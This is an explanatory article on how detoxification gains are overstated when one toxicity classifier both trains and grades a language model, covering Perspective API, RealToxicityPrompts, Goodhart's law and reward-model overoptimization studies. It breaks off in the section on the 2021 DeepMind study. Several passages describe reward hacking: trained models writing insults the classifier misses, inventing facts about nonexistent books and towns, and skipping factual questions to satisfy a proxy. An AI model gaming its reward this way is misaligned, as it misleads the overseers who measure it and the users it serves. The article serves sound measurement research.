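# Overstated detoxification gains when one classifier both trains and scores a language model

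## How one classifier comes to train and grade the same model

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns it learned from a large body of writing. Much of that writing comes from the web, so a model will sometimes follow even a harmless opening with insults, slurs or threats. Detoxification is any change to the model or its outputs that aims to make such text rarer. Developers have to tell toxic text from harmless text both to make the change and to check whether it worked. Because they have millions of texts to sort, they seldom ask people to do it. Instead they use a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a text is to be toxic.

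Often the same classifier is used both to train a language model and to score its toxicity. The model learns the classifier's mistakes along with its correct judgements, and scoring the model with the same classifier does not reveal those mistakes. The reported fall in toxicity can therefore be larger than the fall human readers would find.

### What a toxicity score means

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Whether a remark fits that definition depends partly on who reads it. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, mention sarcasm and political discontent as cases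 where readers differ. They add that the definition leaves out some harms, such as stereotypes that show only over many texts.

A classifier learns what counts as toxic from comments that people have labelled. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released one such collection, now known as Civil Comments, with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Crowd workers marked each of its 1.8 million comments as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say, following the instructions Jigsaw published for Perspective API. Up to ten people judged a typical comment, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), and the label is the share of them who found it toxic. About 8 percent of comments count as toxic.

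During training, the classifier takes a comment and outputs a number p between 0 and 1. If a share q of the raters called the comment toxic, a common measure of the error is −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)], which is smallest when p equals q. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal weights in small steps to reduce this error, so three objections among ten raters pull the output towards 0.3. The procedure gives the classifier no information about why the three objected. Borkan and colleagues warn that such systems often learn the simplest association that predicts the labels, even though that association can be wrong. The principle is the same with more data, such as the 38 million labelled records on which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) trained Jigsaw's newer model in *A New Generation of Perspective API*.

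A score of 0.7 expresses more confidence that a text is toxic than a score of 0.5 does, but the text is not necessarily nastier, as Welbl and colleagues stress. Researchers disagree about how literally to take the score as a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat it as one because Jigsaw calibrates its scores, that is, adjusts them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the scores uncalibrated because Jigsaw made the adjustment on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Their objection has force because the probability depends on how common toxic texts are. Where half the texts are toxic, a calibrated 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. Where only 8 percent are, as in Civil Comments, the same evidence gives odds of 7 × 8 to 3 × 92, a probability of about 17 percent (assuming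 that toxic and harmless texts are otherwise alike in the two collections). The scores still rank texts from less to more likely to be toxic, which is most of what detoxification needs.

Researchers pick a threshold to turn the classifier's score into a label of toxic or not toxic. Gehman and colleagues use 0.5, and other studies use 0.7. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives (texts that the classifier flags as toxic but human raters do not) and more false negatives (texts that raters find toxic but the classifier does not flag). Lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the classifier scores every toxic text higher than every harmless one.

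### Where the classifier enters detoxification

A classifier can influence the training corpus, the choice of each next token, the choice among finished outputs, or the training signal.

Filtering the corpus is the simplest of these methods. The model sees fewer toxic documents in training, so it has fewer to imitate. Welbl and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory scored C4, a large collection of web pages, with Perspective API and trained models only on documents that scored below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.2 kept 85 percent of the documents, and one of 0.05 kept 22 percent.

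Steering leaves the language model's weights alone and intervenes while it writes. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, attach a discriminator, here a classifier of a single layer, to the model's internal activations. Before each new token the method, PPLM for short, works out which small change to the stored activations H would make the wanted attribute a (for instance "not toxic") more probable in the discriminator's output, and applies it:

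ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here ΔH is the accumulated change, α is the step size and γ is a scaling exponent. After three to ten such steps, the model samples its next token from the altered predictions. Dathathri and colleagues caution that, left unchecked, the procedure quickly produces unrealistic text that fools the discriminator, so they penalize divergence from the original model's predictions. For detoxification, they trained the discriminator on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw.

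A developer can also let the model write freely and reject continuations that score badly. Welbl and colleagues sampled up to four continuations of each prompt and kept the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. A toxic continuation gets through only if the classifier gives it a low score, so those that get through are disproportionately false negatives.

In reinforcement learning, the classifier scores the text a model writes, and training makes text with a high reward more probable. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue 85,000 prompts and scored the results with Perspective API. It sorted the texts into five groups by score, marked each group with its own special token, and trained the model on the marked texts. After training, it used the best group's token to prompt the model for text. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback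 Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared two rewards. One was 1 minus the Perspective score of the whole output, and the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the running score. The sentence rewards add up to the starting score minus the final one, so both versions reward a low final score, but the sentence version also identifies which passage raised the score, and it trained the model faster.

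### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Researchers usually compare such methods for English on RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues built this test from sentences of web text, taking 25,000 from each of four equal bands of Perspective score, and split each sentence in two. The first half, about twelve tokens long on average, is the prompt. Perspective rates about 22,000 of the roughly 100,000 prompts as toxic. The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them. Testing one model on the full set produces about 2.5 million continuations, far too many to pay people to read.

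Two numbers sum up the scores. Expected Maximum Toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Probability of Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5. Suppose that the continuations of one prompt receive these scores (the figures are made up):

0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62

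The prompt contributes 0.62 to Expected Maximum Toxicity and counts as toxic for Probability of Toxicity, although its average score is only 0.14. With a second prompt whose highest score was 0.30, Expected Maximum Toxicity would be 0.46 and Probability of Toxicity would be 0.5. If a detoxification method then replaced the first prompt's worst continuation with one that scores 0.10, that prompt's maximum would drop to 0.44, it would no longer count as toxic, and its average would barely change.

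Both metrics, then, describe the worst of many attempts. GPT-2 had a Probability of Toxicity of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, but if all prompts were alike, a rate of only 2.6 percent per continuation would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. By the same arithmetic, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless text in a hundred would give a Probability of Toxicity of about 0.22 to a model that never wrote anything toxic. Welbl and colleagues point out that the test format causes some false positives, because stopping after a fixed number of tokens can cut a word short and leave a fragment that looks like a swearword.

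Gehman and colleagues checked the classifier against their own judgements of toxicity. On 100 web documents, they agreed with the Perspective scores 88 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80 percent and the correlation to 0.65. Perspective API was trained on comments written by people, and it seems to have been less reliable on machine-written text even before anyone had tried to lower a model's score.

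### Three degrees of overlap

How reliable a grade is depends on what the grading classifier has in common with the training classifier, meaning the one that filtered, steered, selected or rewarded the model's text.

At one extreme, the same classifier both trains and grades the model. Lu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both rewarded their models with Perspective API and then reported Perspective scores, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) did the same. In the paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues had already trained GPT-2 further on web documents that Perspective API had scored as non-toxic. They then reported that Probability of Toxicity, also scored by Perspective API, fell from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) treats such access as an advantage worth declaring, noting beside a comparison with PPLM that PPLM could use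 the discriminator that did the final grading.

A weaker overlap occurs when the training and grading classifiers are different but learned from the same labelled data. This is common because Jigsaw made training data public (*Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*). In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one language model on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic, and another on 1.4 million that none had. The ratio between the two models' probabilities for each next token then steers a third model, much as a classifier would, and Perspective API grades the output. Liu and colleagues describe the labels as human, although Hartmann and colleagues list the method among those built on Perspective's own scores. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) also trains on Jigsaw's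 labelled comments and grades with Perspective API. A recheck with a classifier whose weights are public gave the same relative results.

Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to reject outputs so that Perspective API would not both filter and grade. However, they trained that classifier on Civil Comments. The two classifiers certainly share rating instructions and probably share training data, although Borkan and colleagues do not say that Perspective API learned from those comments. The classifiers may differ in their accidental errors, but they will tend to share errors that come from the raters or their instructions.

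An independent instrument, such as a panel of human raters or a classifier trained on other data, uses neither the training classifier nor its labels. In a related task, Dathathri and colleagues used a method called PPLM to steer a model towards positive or negative sentiment. Their discriminator was trained on one set of film reviews, and the external classifier used to check the results was trained on another. Human raters found the intended sentiment in 19.3 percent of texts without PPLM and in 73.7 percent with steering and selection combined. The external classifier found it in 52.2 and 78.8 percent, an improvement about half as large. An independent classifier does not share the training classifier's errors, but it has its own, and here it understated the gain.

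A classifier is called "held-out" if it had no part in detoxifying the model. It may still have learned from the training classifier's labels, so it is not necessarily independent of that classifier.

The last step is to compare the apparent gain, which is the fall in toxicity measured by the training classifier, with the human-rated gain, which is the fall that human raters find in the same models. In Gehman and colleagues' filtering experiment, the apparent gain was 25 percentage points. If human raters using the same measure had found a fall of 15 points, the classifier would have overstated the improvement by 10 points, and if they had found a fall of 30, it would have understated the improvement by 5. In the best-known comparison, by Welbl and colleagues, classifier scores and human ratings fell together on average but disagreed on the texts that the classifier still scored as toxic.

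## Why the training classifier reports a larger fall than the real one

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 continuations, and human raters would call 100 of them toxic. The training classifier flags 80 percent of toxic texts (its sensitivity), or 80 of these 100. It also flags 10 percent of the 900 harmless texts, which adds 90 false positives. It therefore flags 170 texts in total, so the measured toxicity is 17 percent, while the true figure is 10 percent.

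The developer now discards every flagged text, leaving 830 texts, of which 810 are harmless and 20 are toxic ones that the classifier missed. The true toxicity rate has fallen by 76 percent, to 20 in 830, or 2.4 percent. Running the classifier again on the same 830 texts flags none of them, so the measured fall is 100 percent.

The training classifier would report a 100 percent fall in toxicity however poor it was. With a sensitivity of 30 percent, it would miss 70 toxic texts among the 880 that remain, so the real fall would be only 20 percent, but the classifier would flag none of them when used again to score the result. Replacing the discarded texts with new ones that pass the classifier doesn't change this, because the new ones contain the same share of missed toxic texts.

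Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, describe the problem in general terms. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x. The developer wants texts in proportion to p(x) times the true probability that x is harmless, but filtering produces them in proportion to p(x) times the classifier's estimate of that probability. The filter therefore lets through toxic texts when the estimate is too high and discards harmless ones when it is too low. Scoring the filtered texts with the same classifier doesn't reveal these errors, because it applies the same estimate again.

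### What another classifier would report

A second classifier could have the same error rates as the first but make its errors independently, both among toxic texts and among harmless ones. It would also flag 17 percent of the texts at the start. Of the 830 texts that survive filtering by the first classifier, it would flag 16 of the 20 toxic ones and 81 of the 810 harmless ones, or 11.7 percent overall. The share it flags therefore falls by less than a third. This understates the relative gain because most of the texts it flags are harmless, and filtering with the first classifier barely reduces the number of these false positives.

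If the second classifier shares every error with the first, it also flags none of the survivors. Real pairs of classifiers usually share some errors but not all, since many were trained on the same labels. If the second classifier gives the same verdict as the first on a random half of the texts and an independent verdict on the rest, it flags 5.8 percent of the survivors.

| Measured by | Before | After | Relative fall |
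|---|---|---|---|
| True share of toxic texts | 10% | 2.4% | 76% |
| Training classifier | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Second classifier, independent errors | 17% | 11.7% | 31% |
| Second classifier, half its verdicts shared | 17% | 5.8% | 66% |
| Second classifier, all errors shared | 17% | 0% | 100% |

A held-out classifier can therefore overstate or understate the fall. If it shared about 65 percent of its verdicts with the training classifier, its estimate of the relative fall would be correct by coincidence.

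It also matters whether falls are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. True toxicity fell by 7.6 points, while the training classifier reports a fall of 17 and the second classifier, with independent errors, reports 5.3. The second classifier's figure is 0.7 times the true one because its sensitivity minus its false positive rate is 0.7. Someone who knew both rates on the filtered texts could undo the distortion, which is the idea behind correcting a classifier's count with human labels.

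### When the score is the truth plus an error

The example is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control.

For the classifier's scores, as opposed to its yes-or-no verdicts, the effect has a simple formula. Let X be the true quality of a text, with higher values meaning less toxic, and let the score be S = X + Z, where Z is the classifier's error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if X and Z are independent and both normally distributed, the texts with score s have an average true quality of

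E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here E means average and Var means variance. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts X from S, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of S. Because the error is independent of the truth, that covariance is Var(X). If the variance of the truth is three times that of the error, the fraction is three quarters. Selecting texts whose scores are 0.4 better than average then gives a true improvement of 0.3, and the other 0.1 comes from chance errors.

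In this model, the fraction of a score gain that is real also equals the squared correlation between score and true toxicity. Gehman and colleagues report that Perspective API's scores correlate with human judgements at 0.83 on web documents and 0.65 on GPT-2's text. Squaring these suggests that about 69% of a gain would be real on web documents and 42% on generated text. These estimates are rough because toxicity scores are far from normally distributed and the human judgements contain errors too.

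The same reasoning applies to a second classifier with an equally large error Z₂. When selection raises the first score by one unit, the second score rises on average by (Var(X) + Cov(Z, Z₂)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where Cov measures how far the two errors move together. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the second score's average rise equals the true gain. The more the errors overlap, the closer that rise comes to the training classifier's. Independent errors caused an understatement in the counting example only because yes-or-no verdicts compress differences, whereas averages of graded scores do not under these assumptions.

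A classifier's errors do damage when they vary between texts, and more so when they make toxic texts look less toxic. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, a score that is too high by the same constant for every text. Such a score ranks texts in the same order as their true scores, so selecting the best of many loses nothing. A classifier that adds 0.1 to every toxicity score is badly calibrated, but it still picks out the least toxic text.

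### Heavy tails and errors that depend on the text

Under the normal formula, more selection always brings more true improvement, but by less than the score improves. This conclusion depends on how often very large errors occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a measure equal to a goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors are exponential and the goal has an upper limit, the goal improves for a while and then stops improving however high the measure rises, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative and further selection does harm, which they call a strong Goodhart's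 law. They estimate that in such cases a measure with an overall correlation of 0.9 can mislead anyone who selects less than about half of the candidates.

When a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and the error is much more prone to extremes, an extremely good score is probably due to an extreme error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected items returns to its level before selection as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, and the true value has no upper limit, that average instead rises without limit.

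The 830 texts can illustrate both outcomes. Say the developer tightens the cut-off until half of the 810 harmless texts fail. If the classifier scores the 20 missed toxic texts the same way as the harmless ones, half of them fail too, and toxicity stays at 2.4 percent. If it scores them as more harmless than average, for example because they put an insult into formal and polite prose, all 20 may pass, leaving 425 texts in total. Toxicity then rises to 4.7 percent while the average score improves.

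Classifier errors of this sort depend on what the text contains, so they are not independent of its true toxicity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case in which large errors occur where the true value of the goal is low. In that case, maximizing the measure drives the true value to its minimum.

Developers often try to limit such damage by penalizing the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one, averaged over the texts the new model writes. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty gives no guarantee when the score has a heavy tail, because shifting a tiny amount of probability towards a few texts with enormous scores can raise the average score without limit.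 *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that penalties based on a different measure, the Rényi divergence, prevent unlimited inflation for a broad class of tails.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, models trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, they found mostly light tails, though one of the tests was ambiguous. But they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of the truth. A toxicity score has a further safeguard because it must lie between 0 and 1, so no single text can dominate the average. The classifier still passes the polite insults in the example, because they need only a good score, not an enormous one.

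### What training adds to selection

Filtering chooses among texts that the model already writes. Training changes which texts it writes, and with them the classifier's accuracy.

In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(t × score) and rescales the results to sum to one, as Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) set out in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. The number t grows as the penalty weakens. The score is the reward, so it is higher for texts the classifier rates as less toxic. A harmless text and a false negative with equal scores receive the same multiplier. If training did nothing else, it would act as a softer filter on the original model's texts.

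In a real language model, though, an update that makes one text more likely also makes similar texts more likely, including many that the original model almost never wrote, because the model does not store a separate probability for each text. If a style of evasion earns good scores, the model can learn it and apply it to new insults. Those insults may be too rare in the original output to appear among 1,000 samples, so the 80 percent sensitivity, which describes ordinary output, does not apply to them.

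Suppose that after training the model writes 60 toxic texts in 1,000, and the classifier flags only 30 percent of them. It now flags only 2 percent of harmless texts, because the model has learned to avoid words that trigger false alarms. The classifier therefore flags 18 toxic and about 19 harmless texts, and reports a toxicity rate of 3.7 percent. The reported rate has fallen by 78 percent, from 17 percent to 3.7, but the real rate has fallen by 40 percent, from 10 percent to 6. Human labels collected before training would not correct the reported figure, because both of the classifier's error rates have changed.

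Zheng and colleagues showed how badly a toxicity classifier can fail when the texts change in this way. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to insert grammatical mistakes into the toxic comments of a training set, so that bad grammar became a sign of toxicity. In the test set, they put the mistakes into the harmless comments instead. A classifier trained in the ordinary way classified fewer than 10 percent of the test comments correctly. A language model that writes fluent, correct English produces a milder version of this deliberate shift for any classifier trained on carelessly written forum comments.

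They also compared Perspective API with human raters on text that GPT-3 wrote from two sets of prompts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.36 on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and 0.15 on continuations of a template that asked for a statement by a member of some profession in a heated conversation. Changing the prompts was enough to produce text on which the classifier and the raters agreed much less, even though nobody had trained GPT-3 against Perspective API.

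The training classifier can also understate the gain. Suppose a developer uses it to filter the training corpus, and the new model writes 40 toxic texts in 1,000 instead of 100, while the classifier's error rates stay the same. The classifier now flags 32 toxic and 96 harmless texts, so the flagged share falls from 17 to 12.8 percent. That is a fall of about 25 percent, when the real one is 60 percent. The false positives make the improvement look smaller. Filtering a corpus shapes the output only indirectly, so it may leave the error rates nearly unchanged. Overstatement becomes more likely the more directly a method optimizes the classifier's score on the model's own output.

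### A test with a known truth

Measuring the effect requires the true value of a very large number of texts, and human labels are too expensive at that scale. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a model in place of human raters. They studied general answer quality rather than toxicity, but the structure is the same. One learned scorer guides the optimization, and a separate standard measures what the optimization achieved.

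Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the standard. Its scores determined which of two answers to the same prompt counted as better. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy corresponds to the training classifier, and the gold model to the human raters.

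They optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy score as the reward, in most runs without a KL penalty. They used KL divergence to measure how far each method moved the output distribution from the original model's. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

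Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how soon the improvement reverses. The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. This curve cannot be accurate very close to d = 0, where its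 slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted results they hadn't used to choose it.

They relate the two constants to the two mechanisms described above. The gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores reflects ordinary selection on noise, as in the normal formula. Such noise can never make the gold score fall. They attribute the decline, and so most of β, to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

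One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Among 100, it was a muddled answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the standard it learned from, but not any further gap between that standard and what people want.

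Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller later decline. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. More data had the same effects on the gold score, but they did not follow a neat formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

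A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence cannot rank different methods by how hard they optimize. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

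### What later studies confirmed and revised

The rise and fall has appeared in settings that Gao and colleagues did not test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts as the standard, found it in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted those results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes true preference as improving mainly early in training and often worsening afterwards while the reward still rises. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer. On medical questions outside the training domain, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around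 step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent.

The gold score does not always decline, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a KL penalty, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold standard. The gold score levelled off, which they credit to the penalty. Even so, between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. In one run that share rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600. The normal formula predicts a constant share, so the increase suggests that training had moved the model towards texts on which the proxy was less accurate.

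The models learned to produce whatever their proxy scored too highly. One proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of test questions. Another gave high scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained on it left 67 to 98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. In one pairing, heavy formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unbacked gain after reinforcement learning, but for none of it when Wang and colleagues only selected among the original model's outputs. This suggests that, in detoxification, checking filtered outputs can miss faults that appear only after a model is trained against the same classifier.

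Two studies from 2026 examine the effect of more training data. Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers with proxies trained on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and the unbacked share of the gain fell from 42 to 25 to 17 percent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies the law that Gao and colleagues lacked. It proves, in a simplified model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this law fitted the peak gains closely, although a plain logarithm of M fitted nearly as well. More labels therefore make a classifier safer to optimize against, but with steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40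 percent.

A good result on held-out labels is also weaker protection than it once seemed. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a counterexample. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a language model trained against them.

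Retraining the proxy on the model's new outputs addresses the cause of the problem, because the proxy is then trained on the texts it has to score. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a fresh proxy in each, would add β d log k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulation. The gap narrowed from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never closed.

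Choi and colleagues try to predict the human-rated gain before any optimization. From a few hundred texts, each rated by several people, their method estimates a curve A√K + BK, where K is again the KL divergence. A is √2 times the covariance between score and human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the score. B corrects for what happens among the highest-scoring texts, which an overall correlation does not capture. On a collection of rated summaries with an average gain of 0.215, the forecast was off by 0.017, while a forecast based only on the consistency of the ratings was off by 0.088. The method has been tested only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, and choosing the better of two outputs already takes about 0.19. Detoxification in practice goes beyond the tested range, so measuring the human-rated gain still requires people to read the model's output.

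## DeepMind's 2021 study: classifier scores against human ratings

Welbl and colleagues trained a language model, detoxified it in several ways, scored every version with the Perspective API classifier and had people rate samples from eight of them. On average, the human toxicity ratings fell as the classifier scores fell. The two disagreed mainly on the texts that still scored highest, where the classifier's scores were too high. If the models had learned to write insults that the classifier missed, its scores would have been too low.

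### One model and three methods

The base model has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a dataset already filtered with a list of swearwords, insults and slurs. The filtering left C4 fairly mild. Perspective API scores 0.6 percent of its documents at 0.5 or higher, compared with 4.3 percent of GPT-2's training documents.

Welbl and colleagues first filtered C4 with Perspective API and trained a new model from scratch on each filtered version. Their cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 are strict compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 they consider advisable for moderating human comments. Even the mildest filter discards 15 percent of C4, though only 0.6 percent scores 0.5 or more. About 96 percent of the discarded documents therefore score below 0.5, which means they are more likely harmless than toxic by the classifier's estimate.

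The second method rejects finished outputs. DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model often used for classification, on the Civil Comments collection. The model under test writes up to four continuations, and the researchers use BERT's scores to choose which one to keep. BERT classified 96.8 percent of the validation comments correctly, but a classifier that called every comment harmless would be right about 92 percent of the time.

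The third method is PPLM, which steers the model while it writes. Welbl and colleagues trained its discriminator on comments from a Jigsaw competition. The discriminator reached an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and a perfect score is 1. They chose the step size and number of steps that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals.

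Of the three methods, only corpus filtering uses Perspective API, the classifier that also scored the results. Welbl and colleagues note that they could have filtered with BERT, but chose Perspective API because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation". They used BERT to reject outputs so as to avoid this overlap. BERT and the PPLM discriminator still learned from comments labelled for Jigsaw, which develops Perspective API, so none of the three methods is fully independent of the classifier that scored it.

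### What Perspective API reported

The table gives the Probability of Toxicity for the eight models that the human raters later assessed. The first two columns of figures come from the standard test, which uses continuations of 20 tokens. The last two come from a repeat of the test with continuations of up to 100 tokens.

| Model | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, 100 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, 100 tokens |
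|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Corpus filtered at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Corpus filtered at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Corpus filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Output rejection | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Filtered at 0.05, with rejection | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

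In the standard test, the strictest corpus filter combined with output rejection lowered Probability of Toxicity from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic ones. Adding PPLM did not change either probability further, but it slightly lowered Expected Maximum Toxicity, from 0.28 to 0.25 on toxic prompts and from 0.20 to 0.18 on non-toxic ones.

Welbl and colleagues report a 6-fold improvement on toxic prompts and a 17-fold improvement on non-toxic ones over the best earlier result, GPT-2 steered by PPLM, for which Gehman and colleagues had reported 0.49 and 0.17. That model was also trained on a different corpus, so detoxification does not account for the whole difference. Compared with the unmodified model in the table, the reductions are 11-fold and 44-fold. The 17-fold and 44-fold figures are imprecise because a published 0.01 could be rounded from anything between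 0.005 and 0.015, so the 17-fold improvement could be anywhere from 11-fold to 35-fold.

The size of the apparent gain also depends on the metric. On non-toxic prompts, the three methods together lowered Probability of Toxicity by 98 percent but Expected Maximum Toxicity by only 62 percent, from 0.47 to 0.18. Probability of Toxicity counts a prompt only if its worst score is above 0.5.

Output rejection alone scored 0.05 on non-toxic prompts, better than the strictest corpus filter's 0.17, even though only the filter used Perspective API, the classifier that graded the results. Rejection acts directly on the text being scored, which seems to have mattered more here than using the same classifier as the test.

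### The effect of short samples

The 20-token limit causes false alarms from cut-off words, and Welbl and colleagues object that it also often leaves too little context for a judgement. When they repeated the evaluation, they allowed up to 100 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end.

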